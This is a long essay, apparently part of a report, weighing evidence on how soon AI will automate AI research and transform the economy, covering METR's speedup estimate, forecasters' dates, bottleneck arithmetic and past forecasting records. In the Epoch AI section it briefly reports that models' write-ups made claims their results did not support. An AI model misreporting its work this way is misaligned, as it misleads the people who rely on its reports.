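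METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup at the time of the study, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

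Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. It gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Readers can reasonably trust METR's account of what it saw, but the 80% figure is a judgment based largely on unpublished evidence.

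Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so if training computation only grows as usual, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. She estimates that researchers would need a speedup of about 10, so that each did ten days' work in a day. Anthropic's staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12.

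This was not what most forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

If AI doubled the pace of research and the pace then stayed constant, the time left until AGI would only halve. Someone who thought in 2025 that AGI was thirty years away at the old pace should now say fifteen, and someone who thought it was a hundred years away should say fifty. For AGI to arrive by 2027, the pace has to keep rising. METR's figure shows that AI is speeding up research, but it does not measure r. If r is below 1, AI could still double the pace for a while as companies apply it to more of their work, but progress would then slow down.

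### The November forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had given it only a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 in the forecast that Ord reproduced earlier that year.

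They took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives the same number.) By their reckoning, that put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research ideas | July to September 2027 |
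| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their evidence. All of them depend on recent data from the leading companies, mostly Anthropic, and several rely on reports from its staff. If Anthropic's scores or its employees' impressions are misleading, most of the dates would shift together. Most of the simple methods also leave out further acceleration, which would make their dates too late if the feedback loop is strong.

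For the last method, the forecasters ran the model many times with different settings and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. They had considered such runs very unlikely three months earlier, in August, when the chance of a speedup that large was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May, the forecast dates moved later.

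When a measurement produces a result that had less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR's method would report a speedup this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Starting from 4%, the chance that the speedup is real would rise only to 25%. These error rates are invented, and someone who had already expected faster progress would end up with a much higher figure. But METR itself accepted that the total speedup could be as low as 1.3, so keeping only the model runs that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as a fact.

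OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is close to the later dates in the table. It adds that overall progress will probably be slower than its figures for code and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

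### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. Two weeks later, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he changed his mind about what those findings implied.

One of his objections concerns the computation that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in this experimental computation. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computation from its usual level makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should want to give them more chips.

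This changes the forecast even if AI is the reason for the extra chips. Software improvements can lead to further software improvements, at least for a time, but a company can move only so many of its chips to experiments. Once it has moved them, that part of the speedup stops growing unless the company can buy more chips.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff's estimates of their own uplift. The estimates came from informal polls on Slack, an office chat service, in which people picked an emoji to show how much faster the latest model made them. He calculated that even an uplift of 7, well below the 12 they reported in October, would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. The figure follows if making each researcher seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many, since the company could then lose 48 of every 49 researchers and be no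 worse off than if it lost the AI. He suspects few people at Anthropic would accept that trade.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computation, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. He expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

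The OpenAI answers are better evidence than the emoji polls because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to say they would give up colleagues. But the answers measure the gain over GPT-5.2, a fairly capable model from late 2025, so they leave out whatever that model already contributed. They also come from a different company, and a median barely reflects the few researchers who may gain enormously.

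Self-reports have misled people in this field before. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

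If the two smaller effects multiply, 1.24 from experiments and about 1.11 from AI give a speedup of almost 1.4. That is well below the 1.9 METR found at Anthropic, though it happens to match METR's figure for all developers. Tadepalli's explanation is therefore more plausible if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If 1.9 is right, either AI is helping much more than OpenAI's researchers suggest or something else has changed.

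Google DeepMind's recent progress gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Many observers had thought the company was falling behind, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead because they had better internal models to do their research. Google's new Gemini models have since come close to the leaders in public tests. If AI's help with research were already decisive, a company with less of it would probably not have caught up so quickly. Tadepalli admits that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

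His most important objection is about what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as more AI research. People who expect a long wait usually dispute exactly that step, because AI may need data from other fields that no amount of AI research can supply. METR studied progress toward automating AI research, so its assessment gives those people no reason to change their minds. They could accept every number in it and still expect AI to take decades to match experts everywhere. (Limits outside AI research come up again in the next section.)

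There is some evidence of such a gap. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That is impressive for messy office work, but it is a long way from beating top experts at everything. It is also weak evidence of how quickly a superhuman AI researcher could close the gap, since none exists yet.

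### Epoch AI's test of independent research

Epoch AI also tested directly whether AI could do a piece of AI research on its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI system to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models had never seen it, but they could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

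The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gives. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups included claims that their results did not support. Two newer models did better but did not match the human method, although they already had information about it.

Epoch AI's result and METR's assessment can both be true. METR found that AI makes human researchers much faster but could not yet make major contributions alone, and Epoch AI tested AI working alone. A model that writes all the code and runs all the experiments can save a researcher weeks even if it is poor at deciding what to try.

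The test is also hard. It uses a single method, which people chose to publish because it worked, and most human researchers given the same problem might not have found anything as good either. The models tested were public, while METR's figures included stronger models that Anthropic had not released. Still, a superhuman AI researcher would have to pass tests like this easily. If one is coming in 2027, scores should rise from 15% to well above 100% within about a year.

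### Which objections the data can settle

The companies could settle the dispute about experimental computation fairly quickly, because they know how many chips their researchers use. Anthropic could publish how that number changed between 2024 and 2026. A full answer would also need to show how the company divided its computation between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

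Experiments could also replace the self-reports. A company could randomly assign tasks to researchers with and without the newest model and time them. When METR tried something similar with programmers, those who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part because they might have to work without it. An AI company could require its staff to take part, though it would lose some of their time. Even a good experiment would measure speed on separate tasks, and a researcher who finishes each task seven times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to end.

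It is harder to tell a feedback loop from a run of good ideas. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One new method can raise the whole trend for a year or two and look much like AI improving itself. Time would help to tell them apart because, by Cotra's reasoning, ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the faster pace. If Anthropic's progress stayed at twice the old rate through 2027 while computation and hiring grew as usual, that would be good evidence of a feedback loop. A return to the old rate would suggest a one-off gain.

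Data from 2026 cannot give the value of r after full automation, because past estimates come from years when people did the research and the number of chips was growing, and both conditions would change. Figures on AI research also cannot establish whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon match experts in medicine, law or management. The only direct evidence would be AI's performance in those fields once such a researcher exists, and by then the forecast would be of little use.

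## Reasons the transformation could take decades after the technical advance

Suppose a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and a few years later its AI matches top experts in every field. Hospitals, factories, courts and power grids would still look much as they did before, because transforming them takes work that AI can't do yet or that people won't yet let it do. Someone can therefore accept the fastest technical forecasts and still expect a transformed world only in the 2040s or later.

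Sarma and colleagues call this disagreement the "diffusion crux". They treat the survey's forecast of 2116 for automating every occupation as including economic deployment, although the question was only about feasibility.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

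Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI makes 95 hours of a 100-hour job instant, five hours remain and the job goes 20 times as fast. If it makes only 50 hours instant, the job goes twice as fast, however capable the AI is.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
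|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

In the top row, going from fast AI to infinitely fast AI adds almost nothing. Extending AI to more of the work helps far more, especially near the end: going from 95% to 99% raises the limit from 20 to 100. The effects of AI could therefore disappoint people for years and then grow very quickly as AI takes over the last few tasks.

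The same calculation gives a rough limit for a whole economy. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. If AI did all of that work instantly, everyone whose job disappeared moved into the remaining ones, and nothing else changed, output could rise by a factor of 1/0.63, or about 1.6. That is a large gain, equal to about 23 years of ordinary growth at 2% a year, but far smaller than the gain from the Industrial Revolution.

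The formula assumes that every task is necessary in fixed proportions, as in a recipe. Often people can use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce, for example by running a thousand computer simulations to avoid most of the wind-tunnel tests. Economists measure how easily people can do this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The general formula is:

((1 − s) + s × k^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

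This reduces to the bottleneck formula when σ is 0 and becomes k^s as σ approaches 1. The table shows the effect of AI making part of the work 1,000 times faster.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI speeds up half the work | AI speeds up 95% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed recipe) | 2 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 156 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 708 times |
| 2 | 500 times | 950 times |

Output has a ceiling, however fast AI becomes, only if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. Two people who agree about the AI may therefore disagree about whether it will double output or multiply it by 30, simply because they assume different values of σ.

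History suggests that broad kinds of work are poor substitutes for one another. When farming became vastly more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on food rather than replacing houses and medical care with it, and growth came to depend on the rest of the economy. Within a single project, though, people can often find ways around a scarce input, and AI may be good at finding them.

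### Experiments, robots and energy

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. Testing it and preparing to manufacture it took until December, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved two days. More intelligence can help choose better candidates and plan better trials, but doctors still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill. Running a hundred trials at once would produce more vaccines, but the first one wouldn't be ready any sooner.

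New vaccines had usually taken about ten years to develop. Governments and companies cut that to eleven months for Covid-19 by overlapping the stages of testing and paying for factories before the results were in. Much of the usual delay came from caution and a lack of money, so a rich and impatient society could shorten it again.

AI also needs machines to do physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than the year before. At that rate, it would take about 62 years to reach a billion robots, roughly one for every three or four workers. Doubling the number every three years would shorten that to 23 years, and doubling it every year would shorten it to eight.

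Robots could make faster industrial growth possible by building more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses such an "industrial explosion" and the prospect of a century of technical progress in a decade. The first generations of robots would still need mines, motors and factories that people had built. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Ho, 2026) calls for more thought about these physical requirements, using the example of building a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's energy.

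Energy supply may be just as slow to expand. World electricity generation has grown by about 3% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 78 years. China more than tripled its generation between 2000 and 2010, perhaps the fastest expansion on that scale, and at its pace a tenfold increase takes about 20 years. Solar power has grown faster still, doubling about every three years, but from a small base. Nobody knows whether a transformed economy would need ten times as much electricity. If so, the transformation would come in the late 2040s even if the whole world matched China's pace from that decade.

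### Work that AI cannot easily practise

Mathematics and programming give AI faster feedback than most other kinds of work. A company that enters a new market may wait two years to learn whether it was a good idea, and if the venture fails, people may disagree about why. Tadepalli doubts that a superhuman AI researcher would soon match experts in other fields, largely because of this shortage of data.

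Some people who forecast early dates accept part of the argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong".

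Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, goes much further. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he grants that large language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols, but says they will not lead to real intelligence. In late November, according to 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he argued again that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

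He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 10^14 bytes. That is as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. The child took it in by watching the world, and much of what the child learned was never written down.

LeCun's alternative is a "world model", which learns to predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. In Seoul in October, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He expects the next breakthrough to come from systems that do (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

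On the same visit, LeCun said that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and rule over people (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know. He also told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with rogue AI agents were "totally preventable" design failures.

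Mathematics and software are a large exception, since AI research needs those skills most. The comparison with a child is also weaker than it looks, because most of what reaches the eye is repetition, and people born blind become just as intelligent on far less data. The leading companies already train models on images and by trial and error, so even if LeCun is right about the limits of text alone, this might barely delay them. His argument supports a delay in robotics better than a delay in AI generally. It also doesn't require a long delay, since he raised a reported $1 billion to build the missing part.

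### How factories took up electricity

Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories were slow to adopt electric motors, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, and about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew by about 5% a year during the 1920s, forty years after Edison's station opened.

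Cost and factory design were two reasons for the delay. A steam engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to put machines where the shaft could reach them, often on several floors, and turn the whole shaft even when only a few machines were working. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

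The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, in light single-storey buildings with room for overhead cranes. That meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still made money. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design the new factories.

If AI took as long as electricity, its large gains would come around 2062, forty years after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. At twice the speed they would come around 2042, and at five times the speed, around 2030. AI ought to spread faster than electricity did, because the internet it runs over already exists and a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. But many offices now use AI much as those early factories used the large electric motor, to improve one part of the work without reorganizing the rest.

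### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish new AI methods, products that use those methods, and adoption, when people change how they work and organisations and laws adjust. Methods can improve in months, but adoption is slower because it depends on people and institutions.

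AI could be important even if its effects take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called it transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is how Karnofsky defined transformative AI. The Industrial Revolution took several generations.

Caution slows adoption most where mistakes can kill people. Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009. Its sister company Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco only in 2024. A car that drives well 99% of the time is still too dangerous to use as a taxi. The company had to find rare failures on real roads, which took years, and regulators had to give permission one place at a time. Medicine and law have similar rules about who may practise and who is liable, and professionals have an interest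 in keeping them.

A common reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, train the staff and suggest a new way to organise the work, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. New companies can start with AI doing most of the work and take customers from older ones that are slow to change. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project argued that people, including doctors, were already using AI without waiting for their institutions.

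This reply works well for offices but less well for hospitals or power grids, where AI can draft a permit application but someone else has to approve it. By the bottleneck formula, if AI makes half the work of adoption instant, a forty-year process still takes twenty years. Governments could speed up the other half, and competition with other countries might persuade them to, but they may not.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a harder time answering the objection that an intelligence explosion could happen inside a few AI companies that adopt their own models immediately, long before the rest of the economy has adjusted. The result might be dangerous, or powerful enough to overcome the usual obstacles to adoption. Narayanan accepts that his account holds "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

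In a comment on a chart from Anthropic, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is several steps short of automating a whole process, which is itself some way short of faster progress, let alone an explosion. His main evidence is that AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. A moderate speedup is what we would expect if the rest of the work takes as long as before. If writing code was a third of the job, doing it instantly would make the whole job 1.5 times as fast.

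Narayanan expects other thinking jobs to follow the same pattern. Once people understand work well enough to specify it as a task, they can give it to AI. They still have to do the work between tasks, such as deciding what to ask for and judging whether the result is good. He thinks this human bottleneck is useful because it keeps people in control.

His argument is weakest where it assumes that people will keep doing the work between tasks. Programmers once had to break a project into small pieces before AI could help, and now AI does much of that too. If AI keeps taking over larger pieces, s will keep rising, and the formula that now gives 1.5 would eventually give 20. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast also suggests that the gains in AI research are already more than "moderate".

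### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects an enormous transformation but puts it well after 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast conversation with Kokotajlo, his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel says in the introduction that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil himself says 10–20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo's figure is above 50%.

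They mainly disagree about whether the feedback loop in software could produce something like ten years of progress in six months while chips and real-world data stay roughly fixed. Erdil says there is too little evidence for much confidence, though he doesn't call it impossible.

Kokotajlo expects the limits of current systems, including their need for so much data, to "melt away" once companies have automated AI research and it accelerates. He therefore treats the data shortage that Erdil considers a bottleneck as another research problem for AI to solve. Each view is internally consistent, and the choice between them depends on whether clever methods can substitute for experience.

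Erdil now expects AGI sooner than he once did. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, in a 2025 interview he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and found an intelligence explosion implausible. They still expected explosive economic growth, with output doubling every year or two, driven by broad automation, more hardware and many complementary inventions rather than a sudden leap in software.

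His forecast for cases without an explosion may have changed less than the two dates suggest. Suppose an explosion would bring full automation almost at once and has a 20% chance of happening before 2029. To reach 50% by 2040, the other 30 points must come from the 80% of cases without an explosion. That requires a yearly chance of about 4% in those cases, which puts their median around 2045. If the chance of an explosion is 10% instead, their median is around 2042. Most of his shift could therefore have come from taking an explosion more seriously.

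He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If robots will only be learning to fold laundry by then, there is good reason to expect that automating plumbing and surgery will take some years longer.

### The Remote Labor Index, output and jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how much paid work AI can already do. It uses 240 projects taken from real freelance work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took a professional about 29 hours. AI agents attempt the same projects, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's.

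In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The odds of success rose 27-fold in thirteen months. If they rose that much again over the next thirteen months, agents would succeed on about 95% of projects by the end of 2027, though two data points are a poor basis for a trend.

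Data on jobs and pay show less dramatic effects, but the best-known studies are older. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and by the end of 2024 the effect on earnings and hours was too small to detect. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll data and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of that fall.

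These studies are weak evidence that AI spreads slowly, because the AI they covered could do very little of the work. Suppose a client gives every project to an AI agent, pays someone to check the result, and hires a professional whenever the agent fails. If checking takes 10% as long as doing the project, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time makes the process about 7% slower than using professionals alone. An agent that succeeds 41.3% of the time makes it 1.5 times as fast. A sensible client would have ignored AI agents in 2025 and should be trying them now, so on almost any view of how fast AI spreads, we should expect no effect in the older data.

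If checking takes 30% as long as the project, the gain at 41.3% shrinks to a factor of 1.13. The index also leaves out work that requires talking to clients or cooperating with a team, the work Narayanan expects people to keep.

Even complete adoption of AI at its present level would not transform the economy. If AI could do 41.3% of the work that people can do from home, or about 15% of all work, output could rise by 18% under the bottleneck formula. Over ten years, that would add 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling it in a typical rich country. If adoption took thirty years, as it did with electricity, the gain would be about half a point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations.

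AI should affect freelance work first, because clients choose a supplier for each project, don't have to rebuild a factory, and usually don't need a regulator's approval. If AI agents can complete more and more of these projects to an acceptable standard, but professionals' hours and fees hold steady through 2027 and 2028, adoption must be slow even where there are few obstacles. A rapid fall in hours and fees would show that AI can spread quickly through this kind of work, but not how long adoption would take in hospitals or on building sites.

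## How past forecasts have done

Useful figures on freelance work are a year or two away, but many older forecasts can already be checked. For most of AI's history, people expected human-level AI too soon. In the past two years, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI, at least in how well it would do on tests.

### Simon's prediction and the 1973 survey

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had already predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If Simon's 1965 forecast was off by the same factor of four, the right date is 2045, though one case is weak evidence for that correction. Marvin Minsky, another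 founder of AI, wrote in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

In 2016, Muehlhauser went back to the original sources of many such predictions. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Even then, British and American computer scientists in a survey published in 1973 were split roughly between twenty years, fifty years and longer. Fifty years meant 2023, which was too early on any strict definition, so the people who said longer were right. This is one of the few cases in which enough time has passed to check a long forecast.

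After 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs built for narrow commercial jobs. So the common story that AI researchers in every decade since the 1950s have promised human-level AI in twenty years is too simple.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

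*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of past AI forecasts. Researchers had searched the literature from the 1950s onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for its arrival. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single median date. Over a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, the most common range. Predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones people were still making.

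Armstrong and Sotala tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. Sotala compared the predicted dates with how long each person could expect to live. The law implies that the dates would cluster shortly before the predictors' expected deaths, but they did not.

A third conclusion, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet mistake. Sotala (2016) confirmed this in a post with the same title, explaining that the false conclusion came from a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. Grace could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. With the mistake corrected, the study gives no reason to think experts forecast AI badly, but the correction doesn't show that they forecast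 it well.

The collection has other weaknesses. Armstrong used only the median answer from each survey, and a reader of his blog post about the data, *AI timeline predictions*, objected that this threw away the long forecasts. For the 1973 survey, for example, the median leaves out everyone who said more than fifty years. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Because so many of the forecasters knew each other, the collection's ninety-five predictions are much weaker evidence than ninety-five independent ones would be.

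AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* re-examined the usual complaints about AI forecasts and found only two plausible biases of any size. Optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Both make published forecasts earlier than informed opinion as a whole. AI Impacts still guessed that predictions about AI were fairly informative, though less reliable than many other kinds.

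### Twenty years and a hundred years as default answers

Muehlhauser suggests that the dates cluster because people who have no idea when a technology will arrive pick a date between ten and fifty years away. With no clear path to the technology, ten years feels like the soonest they could reasonably say, while more than fifty feels overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. In the data he looked at, the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, as one would expect if people always said the technology was the same number of years away.

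Forecasters also have a self-interested reason to predict something about twenty years away. The date is close enough to attract attention, but far enough off that they may have retired before anyone checks the prediction. One reader of Armstrong's post thought people forget predictions long before then.

The predicted date can keep receding even when the forecast is carefully reasoned. Someone with the 3%-a-year view could say "about 23 years" in 1980, 2000 and 2020 without contradiction, because a constant yearly chance keeps the median the same distance away. By Davidson's rule, they should still lower that chance a little after each failure, unless signs of progress offset the reduction.

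A forecast of a hundred years can be just as uninformative as one of twenty. People who believe AI is possible in principle but see no route to it may say "a hundred years" just to mean "not soon". The longer forecast is also less risky to make, because almost nobody who hears it will live to see whether it was right. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go, but a computer did so nineteen years later.

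One way to tell a default from a real estimate is to see whether it changes when the reasons given for it change. Davidson's figures for AGI do change, because anyone can put in a different starting chance and get a different date. Muehlhauser sometimes persuaded people in conversation that part of their reasoning was wrong, such as how they allowed for AI's small early funding, but their dates rarely changed. He suspected that their reasons had never had much influence on their dates, and that this might be true of his own.

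Sarma and colleagues report that expert forecasts have moved substantially from mid-century toward the near term over about five years. A habit of always saying "twenty years" would have moved the dates later, so it is hard to explain the shift that way, although people can react to fashion as well as to evidence.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is a useful starting point for scoring recent forecasts because it ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another.

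One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another was when there would be an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a classic Atari game.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for "advanced AI" |
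|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI specialists (5 to 9 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

As in the surveys, the superforecasters' dates depended heavily on the question. In a follow-up questionnaire, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. If the chance is the same every year, the median is almost 240 years away. Nearly the same group had forecast that AI would pass a list of four tests within decades.

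In explaining their answers, one team noted about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had not allowed for the difficulties, while others pointed out that machine learning had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected. The early failures may have made the superforecasters too cautious in the short run. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI specialists had given 8.6%.

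### Mathematics and other recent tests

The recent error is clearest in mathematics. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024, their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis. The communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, certified that proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first solution came less than two years after the survey. If the yearly chance of success were constant, a median thirty years away would imply less than a 5% chance of a solution that soon.

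Other groups' forecasts were better, but still not good. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The 17 forecasters behind Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) settled on December 2035. That question counts only a proof that an AI produces independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publishes, so a forecaster could be right about the question despite being badly wrong about when AI could do the mathematics.

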